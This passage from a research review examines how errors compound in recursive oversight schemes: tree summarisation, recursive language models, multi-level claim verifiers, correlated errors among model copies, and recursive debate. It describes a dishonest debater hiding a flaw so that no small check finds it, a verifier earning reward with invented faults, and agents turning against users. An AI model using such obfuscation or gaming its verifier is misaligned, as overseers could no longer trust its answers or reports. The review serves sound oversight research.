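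Training created a further problem at the higher levels. The model learned to merge summaries that a different model had written, but in use it had to merge its own, which could contain different mistakes. Wu and colleagues call this auto-induced distributional shift, and it gets worse higher in the tree, where the input has passed through more steps. They didn't measure how severe it was, but they generally found that more training on passages led to better-rated summaries one level up. This is weaker evidence of transmission than if separate models had worked at the two levels, because the extra training may simply have made the model better at summarising.

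Lower-level errors also made the human feedback less reliable. People agreed with each other less often when the summaries they worked from were incoherent. A wrong or confused answer can therefore mislead both the model at the level above and the people who train it.

Wu and colleagues found evidence in the other direction when they trained a version of the model on only the first part of each tree (10 to 13 passages and the one summary that merges them). On whole books, it did about as well as the version trained on the full tree, although it had not been trained on the second or third level of merging. In a separate test against reference summaries, it scored higher than the full-tree version on one measure of word overlap (43.2 compared with 41.5) and slightly lower on a measure of similar meaning (0.178 compared with 0.182).

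In this case, what the model learned from one level of composition carried over to the levels above. Predicting how a deep tree will perform from a flat test requires something like this to be true. But summarising is an unusually favourable case, because every level involves the same kind of work, unlike in the transit tree. Errors may also still have accumulated up the tree, by the same amount in both versions.

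The comparison is also weaker than it looks because the last full-tree model was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues couldn't rule out a bug or bad luck. One possible cause is that only about a third of the model's training tasks involved passages, compared with roughly nine tenths of the tasks in a finished tree. A better training schedule might have given the full tree an advantage.

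Paul Christiano, a co-author, later explained that the project was mainly a first experiment in recursive oversight. Its main appeal for alignment was that longer books didn't require proportionally more human data. He expected the method to produce worse summaries than training a model on whole books, and thought in retrospect that the team should probably have gone straight to more complicated ways of splitting the task. For example, if a character in the second chapter is missing from the summary of the first, the model should be able to send a question about the character to another model that was given the first chapter. He also hoped researchers would learn something from such projects about how errors propagate. This project split the task in a fixed way that didn't allow follow-up questions, so it tested a more fragile tree than the one he had in mind.

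### Merging with the source text at hand

Wu and colleagues thought that errors might have accumulated less if people had been able to consult the original text, but their models couldn't read enough at once. Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, tested a version of this idea with Llama 3.1, an open model that can read 128,000 tokens. They split novels and court documents of more than 100,000 tokens into chunks of 8,000. At each merge, the model received the summaries from the level below, passages from the source, or both.

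The table shows results for the larger of two Llama models, with passages chosen by a program that extracts important sentences. Agreement measures, from 0 to 100, how well the facts in a summary match those in an expert's summary. The last column comes from checking the claims about one novel by hand.

| What the model reads | Agreement, court documents | Agreement, novels | Correct claims, one novel |
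|---|---|---|---|
| The document in one go, cut off if too long | 41.5 | 35.2 | 60.0% |
| Summaries only at each merge | 48.2 | 42.2 | 59.1% |
| Summaries and source sentences | 49.7 | 45.6 | 72.7% |
| Source sentences only | 42.7 | 23.5 | 48.8% |

Adding source sentences to the summaries improved agreement a little on both kinds of document. Replacing the summaries with source sentences made agreement much worse, because the sentences often described a single event while a summary of the same length covered several. The parent seems to do best with both the lower-level answer and some of the evidence behind it. This fits the results on rumours, where wrong labels did little harm as long as the model also had the matched evidence.

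The hand check only weakly supports the same conclusion. The percentages in the second and third rows are consistent with 22 claims per summary, which would make the difference between them three claims.

Ou and Lapata were concerned that repeated merging can amplify false statements, but they didn't vary the number of levels, so their results can't show whether it does. The repair also gave the model more to read at each merge. In a separate test of the smaller model with source passages only, raising the input limit at each merge from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens increased agreement on novels from 23.3 to 27.9. Some of the benefit of the source sentences may therefore come from the longer input rather than from correcting errors made at lower levels.

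The first two rows do compare a tree with no tree. Merging did better on agreement, and the share of correct claims in the one novel was almost the same. If errors were compounding badly, summaries made by repeated merging should have contained many more false claims. But reading a long novel in one go is far from perfect, since the model can miss things, and some of the documents were too long to fit. Merging's advantage here probably has more to do with the length of the text than with the depth of the tree.

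### Recursive language models

Unlike models that merge summaries, a recursive language model can request information it is missing. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, store a long prompt in a coding environment and at first give the model little more than the prompt's length and a way to access it. The model then writes code to search the text, cut it up and send pieces to other models with questions. It reads some of the results and can send more questions before it answers.

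Depth here is a limit on how many levels of nested calls are allowed. At a limit of 0, the model can run code but can't call another model. At 1, it can call ordinary language models. At 2 or 3, the models it calls have their own coding environments and can make further calls. A limit of 2 therefore permits two splits, as this report counts them, but the model may use only one or none.

Zhang and colleagues tested all four limits with GPT-5 as the main model and the smaller GPT-5-mini answering its calls. CodeQA consists of questions about a large collection of code, and BrowseComp+ of questions whose answers are spread across several of 1,000 documents. OOLONG requires the model to classify nearly every entry in a long list and combine the results, and OOLONG-Pairs requires it to consider nearly every pair of entries. Scores are out of 100.

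| Setting | CodeQA | BrowseComp+ | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Limit 0 (code only) | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Limit 1 | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Limit 2 | 66.0 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| Limit 3 | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

On the first two tasks, most of the improvement over GPT-5 alone comes from the coding environment, without any calls to another model. GPT-5 alone scored badly on these tasks largely because the material often didn't fit in its context window. On OOLONG, the first level of calls made a large difference, but further levels made almost none. OOLONG has 50 questions, so the rise from 56.0 to 58.0 is equivalent to about one question.

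Only OOLONG-Pairs improved with every level. Extra spending doesn't explain this, because the average cost per question was 33 cents at depth limits 1 and 2 and 39 cents at limit 3. This is probably the best evidence in this literature that a deeper tree can do better than a shallower one on the same task. The evidence is still thin, because the task has only 20 questions and the limit doesn't show how many levels the model used. The number of pairs also grows with the square of the list's length, so splitting can help more on this task than on most.

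*Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty*, an Apple paper by Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), tested the first two settings again on three of the same tasks, using GPT-5 and the open model Qwen3-Coder. The next table shows how many points each team's scores changed when the model could call other models, compared with code alone.

| Task | Model | Zhang and colleagues | Alizadeh and colleagues |
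|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQA | GPT-5 | +4.0 | −5.7 |
| CodeQA | Qwen3-Coder | −10.0 | +6.0 |
| BrowseComp+ | GPT-5 | +3.3 | −3.7 |
| BrowseComp+ | Qwen3-Coder | −1.3 | +0.8 |
| OOLONG | GPT-5 | +20.0 | +2.5 |
| OOLONG | Qwen3-Coder | +4.5 | +6.6 |

For both models, the two teams disagree about whether the calls help on CodeQA and BrowseComp+. The simplest explanation is that results on these tasks vary from run to run by at least as much as one level of calls changes them, though the teams' procedures also differed slightly. The Apple team used a language model to grade the answers and limited the time for each step. On OOLONG, both teams found a gain for both models, but the gains they found for GPT-5 differed considerably in size.

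Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that recursion isn't the main reason these systems work. They had the model attempt each question eight times, kept the attempts that gave the most common answer, and chose among those by the model's stated confidence and the length of its reasoning. For Qwen3-Coder on BrowseComp+, this raised the score from 37.1 to 59.7, a much larger gain than allowing recursive calls produced. With this selection, GPT-5 did better without recursive calls on two of the three tasks, while Qwen3-Coder did better with them on all three. Because the selection uses extra computation for more attempts, its gains are weak evidence about the effect of depth. They suggest that a developer with a fixed budget may get more from repeating a shallow tree than from adding a level to it.

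In *Think, But Don't Overthink*, Wang (2026) makes the clearest claim that depth does harm. Wang tested limits 1 and 2 with two open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. The baseline was the model alone with the full text in its prompt and no coding environment, so it differs from limit 0 above. S-NIAH is a simple task in which the model has to find one number hidden in a long text.

| Task | Model | Model alone | Limit 1 | Limit 2 |
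|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-NIAH | DeepSeek v3.2 | 100.0 | 85.0 | 70.0 |
| S-NIAH | Kimi K2 | 100.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| OOLONG | DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.0 | 42.1 | 33.7 |
| OOLONG | Kimi K2 | 86.6 | 60.0 | 55.0 |

Accuracy fell from limit 1 to limit 2 in three of the four rows, and Wang concludes that deeper recursion makes models overthink. But each figure comes from one run on 20 questions. DeepSeek's drop from 85% to 70% is a difference of three questions, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 45% of the time if the two settings were equally accurate. Its drop from 100% to 70% would arise by chance only about 2% of the time, but those two settings also differ in that only the second includes the coding environment.

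Answer format accounts for some of the other differences. DeepSeek scored 0 on OOLONG, but Wang found that it had worked out the answers and given them in long explanations, while the scoring program expected a short fixed form. The apparent gain of 42 points from recursion is therefore at least partly a gain in following instructions. Kimi K2 sometimes returned a line of code that would print the answer, which the scoring program marked wrong. Every recursive run with Kimi K2 had failed because the program couldn't find the answer, until Wang changed the software to remove the model's reasoning from its output.

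In one of DeepSeek's failures at limit 2, the model had to find the "special magic numbers for unknown" mentioned in the text. It replied with 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, which physicists call the magic numbers of atomic nuclei. Wang blames deep recursion for making the model lose touch with the text. That may be right, since a model further down the tree could have received the question without the text it referred to. But the word "unknown" looks like a placeholder that the test program never filled in, and the model might have answered a clearer question correctly despite the extra level.

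More computation doesn't explain the lower scores either. On S-NIAH, DeepSeek's average time per question rose from 3.6 seconds alone to 89 seconds at limit 1 and 345 seconds at limit 2, but it used fewer tokens at limit 2 than at limit 1. In Wang's logs, models made one call after another to check answers they already had. This is a drawback of letting a parent send follow-up questions to get missing context, because it can keep sending them when nothing is missing.

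Kimi K2's results on OOLONG are harder to explain by format alone. It scored 86.6 when it read the whole list, which was at most about 65,000 tokens long. Its score fell 27 points at limit 1 and another 5 at limit 2. Alizadeh and colleagues also found that recursion often made results worse when the text fitted in the model's context window. If the same pattern held in larger samples, most of the loss would come from no longer reading the whole text at once, and relatively little from adding the second level. Testing that would require a record of which lower-level answers were wrong, but these studies compare only final-answer scores.

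## Claim verifiers that already split claims more than once

Some fact-checking and grading programs do more than the single split used in a claim-level reward. Researchers may call any of these programs deep, but they work differently. To check the claim that a fault in Helen Marsh's design brought down the Calder Bridge in 1974, a program could split the claim into parts and split some of those parts again. It could keep the claim whole and check it in several rounds, first against a summary, then against the newspaper article the summary is based on, then against the inquiry report the article is based on. Or it could judge the claim once and have another model check the first model's reasoning.

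Only repeated splitting combines verdicts at one level after another, as HCH does with answers. When a program rechecks a whole claim, the new verdict replaces the old one. When a model checks a verifier, it judges the verifier's work and does not combine verdicts on parts into a verdict on the whole.

### Splitting again when the evidence is weak

In *ToE* (short for Tree of Evidence), Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a fact-checker that comes fairly close to a nested tree. For each claim, the program searches the web, Wikipedia, fact-checking sites and social media. A small neural network then turns the evidence into two scores between 0 and 1: veracity, the estimated probability that the claim is true, and reliability, how strongly the evidence supports that estimate.

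A language model splits the original claim into two to four subclaims, whatever the claim's reliability. Each subclaim gets a weight for its importance, and the weights add up to one. The model splits any subclaim whose reliability is below 0.7 in the same way, and the resulting subclaims can be split again.

For the claim about Marsh, the subclaims and scores might look like this:

| Subclaim | Weight | Veracity | Reliability |
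|---|---|---|---|
| Marsh designed the bridge | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| The bridge collapsed in 1974 | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| A design fault caused the collapse | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.6 |

ToE's basic rule calculates a parent claim's veracity by averaging the veracity of its subclaims, weighted by importance and reliability. If the program multiplies the two weights, the parent's veracity is 0.61. ToE labels a claim true above 0.6, false below 0.4 and uncertain in between, so it would narrowly accept this claim even though the decisive part is probably false.

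The third subclaim has a reliability of only 0.6, so the program splits it again. Suppose it finds the inquiry report at the next level, which states that a ship struck the bridge. If the subclaim's veracity falls to 0.02 and its reliability rises to 0.9, the parent's score drops to 0.49 and its label changes to uncertain. The second split helps, but under this rule even perfect evidence about the cause couldn't change the parent's label to false, because the two true subclaims keep the average too high.

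A second network learns to replace this averaging rule, using the correct labels of the original claims. It also receives each parent's own scores from before the split, so a parent's verdict doesn't depend entirely on its subclaims. But for claims further down, the network's training targets come from the averaging rule, not from people who know the right answers. A wrong verdict in the middle of the tree could therefore go unnoticed as long as the top verdict was right.

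The trees are also small. Wang and colleagues allow a depth of five but evaluate at most 20 claims per tree. A full tree with five levels of splitting would have 63 claims even if each split produced only two subclaims. Evaluation stops earlier if the top score settles or becomes decisive.

With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the language model, ToE was more accurate than all seven rival methods on four sets of claims, by 4 to 24 percentage points. With the smaller gpt-oss-20b, it came first on two sets and was 2 and 4 points behind the best rival on the others. Each trial used 50 claims, so a difference of 4 points is two claims. Most of the rivals didn't search for evidence at all, and none was a version of ToE with a shallower tree. The search program could query PolitiFact, the original source of the statements in three of the four test sets, and may sometimes have found the published verdict.

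In the ablation, Wang and colleagues removed search tools but didn't change the tree. Accuracy fell from 80.0% to 56.6% without Wikipedia and the fact-checking sites, apparently on a set of 30 claims. So the experiments support searching many sources, but they don't show whether the second or third level of splitting improves anything. Comparing shallow and deep trees afterwards wouldn't show this either, because ToE splits further when evidence is poor, so its deeper trees will tend to contain the harder claims.

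ToE uses its scores as a training reward, but only to train the program that chooses where to search, not to teach a model to write more accurate answers. The reward is higher when a search raises the reliability score or moves the veracity score in either direction, and each search carries a small penalty. The network that produces these scores was trained on a language model's judgements, so the reward depends on how convincing the network rates the evidence and only indirectly on whether the verdict is right.

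### Trees that reduce to a list

King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, use a tree of claims to estimate, from a record of an AI agent's actions, whether the agent completed its task. The top claim is that the agent succeeded. A language model extends the tree by either splitting a claim into subclaims that are each necessary and together sufficient, or restating a general claim in terms of the particular task. For example, it might restate "the bug is fixed" as "the loop processes every item exactly once".

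Each step should leave a parent equivalent to the conjunction of its children, which means that the parent is true exactly when all of them are true. The language model attaches evidence from the record to each leaf, and an estimator gives the leaf a probability. The program then treats the leaves as independent and multiplies:

confidence in success = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ

For Marsh's three subclaims, the product of the veracity scores is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.10, or about 0.09, compared with ToE's 0.61. Multiplying works much better for a claim that needs all its parts to be true, but it also lets a wrong leaf score distort the result much more. In one of King and colleagues' examples, an agent entered a status that the system didn't allow, received an error message and corrected the entry. The evidence attached to the leaf on policy compliance included the error but not the correction, so that leaf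 scored 0.10. The other two leaves scored 0.95 and 0.93, but the top-level score was only 0.08, even though the agent had completed the task. The method had no way to obtain the missing context when it computed the parent's score.

The graph can be several levels deep, but a flat list of the same leaves would get the same score, because multiplying the leaf scores in stages gives the same result as multiplying them all at once. The levels affect the score only by influencing which leaves the language model writes.

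The same is true of many rubric trees. *PaperBench* (2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, tests whether agents can replicate machine-learning papers. Its rubrics divide 20 papers into broad requirements, then narrower ones, ending in 8,316 leaves that a judge marks as met or not met. Each parent's score is a weighted average of its children's scores, so a leaf worth a quarter of a section that is worth half the paper counts for an eighth of the total. A flat list of the leaves with these combined weights would give the same total. The judge marks only the leaves, so the higher levels can't introduce errors of judgement. OpenAI presented PaperBench as a test of agents, not as a training reward.

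King and colleagues kept their graphs fixed and compared several ways of combining the leaves. Calibration error is the typical gap between stated confidence and the actual success rate, so lower is better. The ranking score is the chance that a successful attempt receives more confidence than a failed one, and guessing gives 0.50. The table shows results for business tasks and synthetic programming tasks.

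| Rule | Calibration error, business | Ranking, business | Calibration error, programming | Ranking, programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the leaves | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Lowest leaf | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Product of the leaves | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.55 |

Multiplying made the confidence scores much more realistic but slightly worse at separating successes from failures. Most likely, the leaf scores were too high, and multiplying many of them brought the overall score down to about the right level. If so, compounding is useful because it cancels out overconfidence.

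The size of this correction depends on how many leaves there are and how the estimator scores them. Ten leaves scored at 0.95 each multiply to 0.60, and twenty multiply to 0.36. A finer split would leave the product unchanged if the estimator scored the smaller claims correspondingly higher, but it may not. In the main test on business tasks, where agents succeeded 39% of the time, average confidence was 0.39 with the open model Qwen-3.8 27B and 0.15 with GPT-5.6 Sol. The product is also too low when leaves tend to be true or false together. Without knowing how twenty leaves at 0.95 depend on one another, we can say only that the chance of all being true is between 0 and 0.95.

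King and colleagues limited each path through the graph to five refinements. Restatements count towards this limit, although they don't split anything. The model is instructed to generally restate a claim only once, so a path of five probably contains about four splits as counted here. When they raised the limit from five to eight, the deepest graphs stayed at five. This shows that the language model stops refining by itself, but they didn't measure how accuracy changed with depth. The method requires no training, and they didn't use its scores as a reward.

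### Whether the splits are valid

The composition error of such a tree comes mainly from bad splits and from the assumption of independence, since the multiplication itself can't go wrong. King and colleagues used three language models to judge splits in 300 graphs. On programming tasks, the subclaims were sufficient for their parent in 92% to 99% of checks on GPT-5.6 Sol's graphs, depending on the judge, and in 67% to 82% on Qwen's. Restatements did worse, keeping the original meaning in 14% to 75% of checks across all the tasks, models and judges.

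All three judges preferred GPT-5.6 Sol's graphs on equivalence, yet Qwen's confidence scores were better calibrated on every benchmark. King and colleagues conclude that useful estimates don't require perfect splits. That seems right, but it also means a well-calibrated top score is weak evidence that the tree below it is sound, because bad splits and overconfident leaves can offset each other.

Mathematics allows a stricter check. *VERIFY-RL* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) works with derivatives of nested functions, where the rules of calculus determine how to split a problem. Differentiating sin(cos(tan(x²))) takes three nested splits, because the chain rule requires the derivative of cos(tan(x²)), which requires that of tan(x²), which requires that of x². A program checks that each subproblem is no harder than its parent (and strictly easier when the chain rule applies), that its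 answer appears in the parent's answer, and that a rule of calculus connects the two problems.

Splits made with these rules always pass, but when a language model proposed the subproblems, 21.6% failed at least one condition. In 5.8% of cases the subproblem wasn't easier, in 11.3% its answer didn't help with the parent, and in 8.7% no rule connected the two. If failures were independent, all three splits on a path would be valid only 48% of the time. These figures may not carry over to claim checking, where a useless subclaim can be harmless, but they suggest that splitting errors can be common even when the problem has a clear structure.

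Qasim and colleagues also varied depth, but only in the training material. They trained a small model on hard problems together with the subproblems from zero, one, two or all levels of splitting, and overall accuracy was 57.0%, 66.2%, 73.0% and 79.6%, respectively. When tested, the model solves each problem in one go, and no answer or verdict passes from a subproblem to its parent. The reward in the main experiments depends only on the final answer and its format.

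In an extra experiment, the model also earned rewards for naming the right rule, using the subproblem's answer and getting intermediate steps right. This was the closest the paper came to rewarding the parts of a nested solution, and it added only 1.0 point.

The test has 20 problems at each of five difficulty levels, so a single run should give multiples of 5% at each level. Many reported scores, such as 32% and 68% on the hardest problems, don't fit this. They might be averages over several runs, but Qasim and colleagues don't say so. More levels also meant more practice on easier problems, which could account for some of the gain. The researchers estimate that the invalid splits made by a language model would reduce the gain by about 4.8 points, but they calculated this by multiplying the total gain of 22.6 points by 21.6%, not by training on those splits.

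### Checking one claim in several rounds

*VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) splits claims repeatedly but doesn't give the pieces separate verdicts. It is designed for text that a model produces in several steps, such as a book summary made by merging chapter summaries. It extracts claims from the final text, splits each into subclaims, and then tries to split those again, with a maximum of 20 attempts. The subclaims help another model find relevant sentences, and the verifier then judges the original claim as a whole. Judging the whole claim avoids one of the splitting errors described earlier. If a sentence says that load tests persuaded Marsh to recommend concrete, the verifier still has to judge whether the tests persuaded her.

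The program first compares the claim with the texts that the model used to write the final version. If they support it, the program moves back to the texts behind the selected sentences, and continues until it reaches the source. If a chapter summary supports the claim but the chapter doesn't, the model probably introduced the error when it summarised the chapter. If the claim has no support in the first round, the model probably introduced it in the last merge.

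Since each round judges the same claim again, wrong verdicts don't combine as they do in a tree. A wrong acceptance in an early round does little harm if a later round compares the claim with the source and rejects it. But if the program stops at the first rejection, a wrong rejection is final. The claim then has to pass every round, so wrong rejections add up over the rounds much as they do for a parent that needs every part to be right.

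Metropolitansky and Larson tested stopping after one rejection and after three in a row. They used 734 claims from summaries of 22 books and 560 claims from answers about 1,479 news articles. The claims had human labels, either new or reused from earlier work.

| | Supported claims accepted, books | Unsupported claims rejected, books | Supported claims accepted, news | Unsupported claims rejected, news |
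|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after one rejection | 82.8% | 86.5% | 76.2% | 89.8% |
| Stop after three in a row | 96.4% | 70.8% | 96.7% | 55.9% |

Waiting for three rejections keeps many true claims from being rejected but lets through many more false ones, especially on the news articles. Neither rule is better in general. A developer who worries about false statements would probably stop after one rejection, even though that rejects about a fifth of supported claims.

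To test whether the extra rounds help, they replaced VeriTrail's method of selecting evidence with a simple search for similar passages. They compared this version, which stops after one rejection, with the same search applied directly to the source, using 415 claims. The next table shows the results when each search returned 15 passages.

| | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims rejected | Balanced accuracy | Macro F1 |
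|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books, source only | 81.0% | 64.5% | 72.7% | 66.6% |
| Books, several rounds | 66.8% | 83.9% | 75.4% | 61.5% |
| News, source only | 92.6% | 47.7% | 70.2% | 72.2% |
| News, several rounds | 79.3% | 86.4% | 82.8% | 77.7% |

Metropolitansky and Larson judge these results by macro F1 and conclude that the extra rounds helped on news but not on books. On balanced accuracy, the version with several rounds did better on both, including when each search returned 5 or 25 passages. The two measures give different results because most claims have support, so wrong rejections quickly lower the F1 score for unsupported claims. In every comparison, the program rejected more true and false claims when it ran more rounds. On books, with 25 passages per search, it rejected almost half of the supported claims.

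The full VeriTrail, which uses a language model to select the evidence, outperformed both versions. It cost between $0.90 and $2.12 per claim with GPT-4o, and between $0.06 and $0.14 with some cheaper models. Metropolitansky and Larson use it to check finished text and don't train a model on its verdicts. As a reward, it would have one clear advantage over a flat check, because it could identify the step that introduced an error as well as the claim that contains it.

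### Checking the verifier

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, uses a second verifier in training to check the first. The first verifier reads a mathematical proof, describes any problems and gives the proof a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. DeepSeek initially rewarded it for matching scores from human experts. But it could earn this reward by giving a flawed proof the right low score, even if it described faults that the proof didn't contain.

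DeepSeek therefore trained a meta-verifier to check whether the problems the verifier described were real and justified its score, and made the meta-verifier's rating part of the verifier's reward. The meta-verifier's average rating of the verifier's explanations rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's accuracy in predicting the experts' scores stayed the same. DeepSeek then used the verifier's scores to train the model that writes the proofs.

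So the extra layer mainly improved the reasons for the verdicts. This gain may be somewhat overstated, because the meta-verifier both supplied the reward and measured the result. Better reasons with the same labels would not change a claim-level reward that counts only labels. They could matter more in recursive amplification, where a parent that reads an explanation may act on a nonexistent fault it describes, even when the verdict is correct.

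## Shared mistakes, planted flaws and the effects of training

Almost all the error rates given so far come from ordinary answers that nobody wrote to fool a verifier. A deep tree used for training would work under harder conditions. Copies that check one another may make the same mistakes, a capable model may put its errors where small checks miss them, and each round of training changes both the answers and the judges. A developer could therefore measure the error rate on ordinary answers correctly and still badly misjudge the rate in such a system.

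### When every copy makes the same mistake

Suppose three copies of a verifier judge a claim and the majority decides. If each copy is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that the majority is wrong is:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

If each copy is wrong 60% of the time, the same formula gives an error rate of 64.8% for the majority vote. Voting reduces error on claims a copy usually gets right and increases it on claims a copy usually gets wrong.

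An average error rate may not show how much voting will help. If a verifier is wrong 15% of the time on every claim, a majority vote of three copies lowers its error to 6.1%. A second verifier might also average 15%, but be wrong 10% of the time on nine tenths of claims and 60% of the time on the hard tenth. A vote of three then lowers the error only to 9.0%. Seven copies lower it to 7.3%, but adding more raises it back towards 10%, because the majority vote of many copies is wrong on nearly all the hard claims.

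A commenter on Christiano's post about reliability amplification objected that the scheme assumes an agent has a small chance of failing on any given input, and does harm on inputs where the agent will probably fail. The commenter then realised that Christiano meant a different kind of failure, where an agent turns against the user at random, whatever the input. But it is unclear where such random failures would come from if agents start with inputs too simple to corrupt them and every later step preserves their good behaviour.

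Christiano treated inputs that reliably cause failure as a separate problem, which he called security amplification. If a clever argument would persuade one copy of him to sabotage a project, it would persuade ten copies too. He proposed splitting questions until no copy sees anything complicated enough to contain such an argument. If the copies can split every question into pieces simpler than the simplest harmful input, misleading the group takes a more complex input than misleading one copy. A group made of such groups should be even harder to mislead.

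This requires a measure of complexity. Christiano suggested measuring a question's complexity by how unlikely a person would be to come up with it when picking questions at random, though he was sure this wasn't quite the right definition. "When did the bridge collapse?" could come up in many investigations, so a person is more likely to pick it than the main question of any one investigation, which makes it simpler. If each question has 16 subquestions, a subquestion has to leave out about five bits of information about its parent, so someone who saw only the subquestion would have at most a 1 in 32 chance of guessing the parent.

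The protection works by removing context, so a checker who is harder to mislead is also more likely to leave out something like the ship. Christiano accepted that the group would lose some abilities. For example, translation will get worse if no copy may read a whole French sentence. He left open whether copies limited to very simple questions could still solve arbitrarily hard problems together.

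### How often models fail together

Several teams have measured how much the errors of different models overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how more than 350 models answered multiple-choice questions. In one set, with 71 models and four options per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. In a larger set, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

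These figures show how often two wrong answers match, but not how often two models are wrong on the same question. The second rate is the important one for verifiers that can only answer "supported" or "unsupported", because their wrong answers to the same question always match.

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on shared mistakes in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* They gave 15 models 305 four-option questions. The models were right 75% of the time on average, and a majority vote was right 84.3% of the time. If the models' mistakes had been independent, the vote would have been wrong on only about 2% of questions instead of 15.7%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right.

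Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that voting doesn't help seems too strong. They base it on the best single model's score of 90.5%, but the vote did almost ten points better than the average model, and it probably lost to the best one partly because weak models had equal votes. Some of the hardest questions were also unfair, since they referred to a document the models didn't have. In a tree, however, a badly split subquestion can omit a document in the same way, and every copy that receives that subquestion is then likely to fail.

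Forecasting errors overlap even more. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Earlier work on human forecasters typically found correlations between 0.1 and 0.3, though the questions may not be comparable. Averaging three equally good forecasts removes about 15% of the squared error when the correlation is 0.77, compared with about 53% when it is 0.2.

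All these comparisons are between different models, while HCH relies on copies of one person and iterated amplification on copies of one model. Copies share all their training, so their failures will overlap even more when the model gets a question wrong consistently. If it errs only occasionally, repeated attempts can fail on quite different questions.

### A million steps without an error

The most impressive case of correction by voting involves slips of this kind. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues had a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves disks between three pegs and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In each call, the model received the current position, the last move and a strategy for the whole puzzle, and returned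 one move and the resulting position.

The program kept sampling answers for a move until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If each sample is right with probability p and there is only one rival answer, the chance that the right answer wins is:

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

Suppose the model is wrong once in 1,000 moves. Without voting, it would almost certainly fail within the first ten thousand moves. Meyerson and colleagues required the winning move to lead by three votes. With that rule, a wrong move would win about once in a billion decisions, and the whole solution would succeed 99.9% of the time. Each extra vote in the required lead allows a task about a thousand times longer. In the actual run, the system made every move correctly.

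One wrong move would have spoiled the solution, so this is good evidence that errors don't have to grow out of control over many dependent steps. But the result depended on favourable conditions. The researchers supplied the strategy and the division into steps. Each step had one right answer, which the program could recognise by exact comparison, and the model was far more likely to give that answer than any other. In a trial on 10,000 random steps, two runs never failed on the same step.

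Even so, some steps were much harder than others for no apparent reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. The program discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because the model's reasoning was more likely to have gone wrong in them. With looser rules for discarding answers, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps than independent errors would explain. If the model had usually been wrong on even one step, the run would probably have failed there, and requiring a larger lead in votes would have made failure more likely.

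Meyerson and colleagues also tried a more general version that splits large multiplications recursively and votes on both the splits and the answers. They call the early results promising, but multiplication has exact answers, unlike the question of which transit design is more useful.

### Flaws that no small step reveals

Voting and the error formulas treat mistakes as accidents, but a capable writer can choose where to put a flaw. In recursive debate, one AI system splits its answer into subclaims, an opponent picks one to dispute, and they repeat this until a person can judge what is left. Experiments with human debaters revealed a weakness in this method, which Beth Barnes described in *Debate update* (2020) and called the obfuscated arguments problem.

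Suppose a debater falsely claims that a certain 600-digit number is prime. The debater splits the possible factors into a huge number of ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. A quick calculation can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors, so the opponent may know that the claim is false. But the opponent can't tell which range contains a factor, and the dishonest debater may not know either. Almost every range a judge could check will contain none.

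Checking more steps helps less if the judge sometimes rejects sound ones. If a structural calculation for the Calder Bridge has 1,000 steps and one flaw, a judge who checks ten random steps finds the flaw 1% of the time. A judge who checks every step but wrongly rejects 1% of sound ones will reject about ten steps in a perfect calculation and at most about eleven in the flawed one, so the two would be very hard to tell apart by counting rejections.

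A claim-level reward reduces part of this problem because the verifier checks every claim, so a writer can't rely on a false one going unexamined. But the writer can still choose a falsehood that the verifier tends to accept, or put the falsehood in the relation between claims, as in Marsh's biography. Adding levels creates more of these relations and leaves fewer judges who can see enough of the argument to notice a bad one.

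### An opponent who doesn't have to find the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes different rules. A prover, Alice, splits a claim into subclaims. An estimator, Bob, gives each subclaim a probability. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or right, and the debate continues with that subclaim.

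In *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a human judge decides in each round whether Bob's figures for the new subclaims fit his earlier figure for the claim above them. Alice gains points if they don't fit and she predicted the direction of the error. She loses points if her prediction was wrong, and gets nothing if she had said Bob's figure was right. Bob's score is always the negative of Alice's. In the last round, the judge decides whether the remaining claim is true. The stakes more than double each round, so a late success outweighs all earlier losses.

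Under these rules, Bob can choose probabilities that allow for a mistake somewhere without having to locate it. If Alice doesn't know where the mistake is, her guesses about his figures will be no better than a coin flip. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can do this with computation comparable to Alice's, so on average she gains almost nothing by lying.

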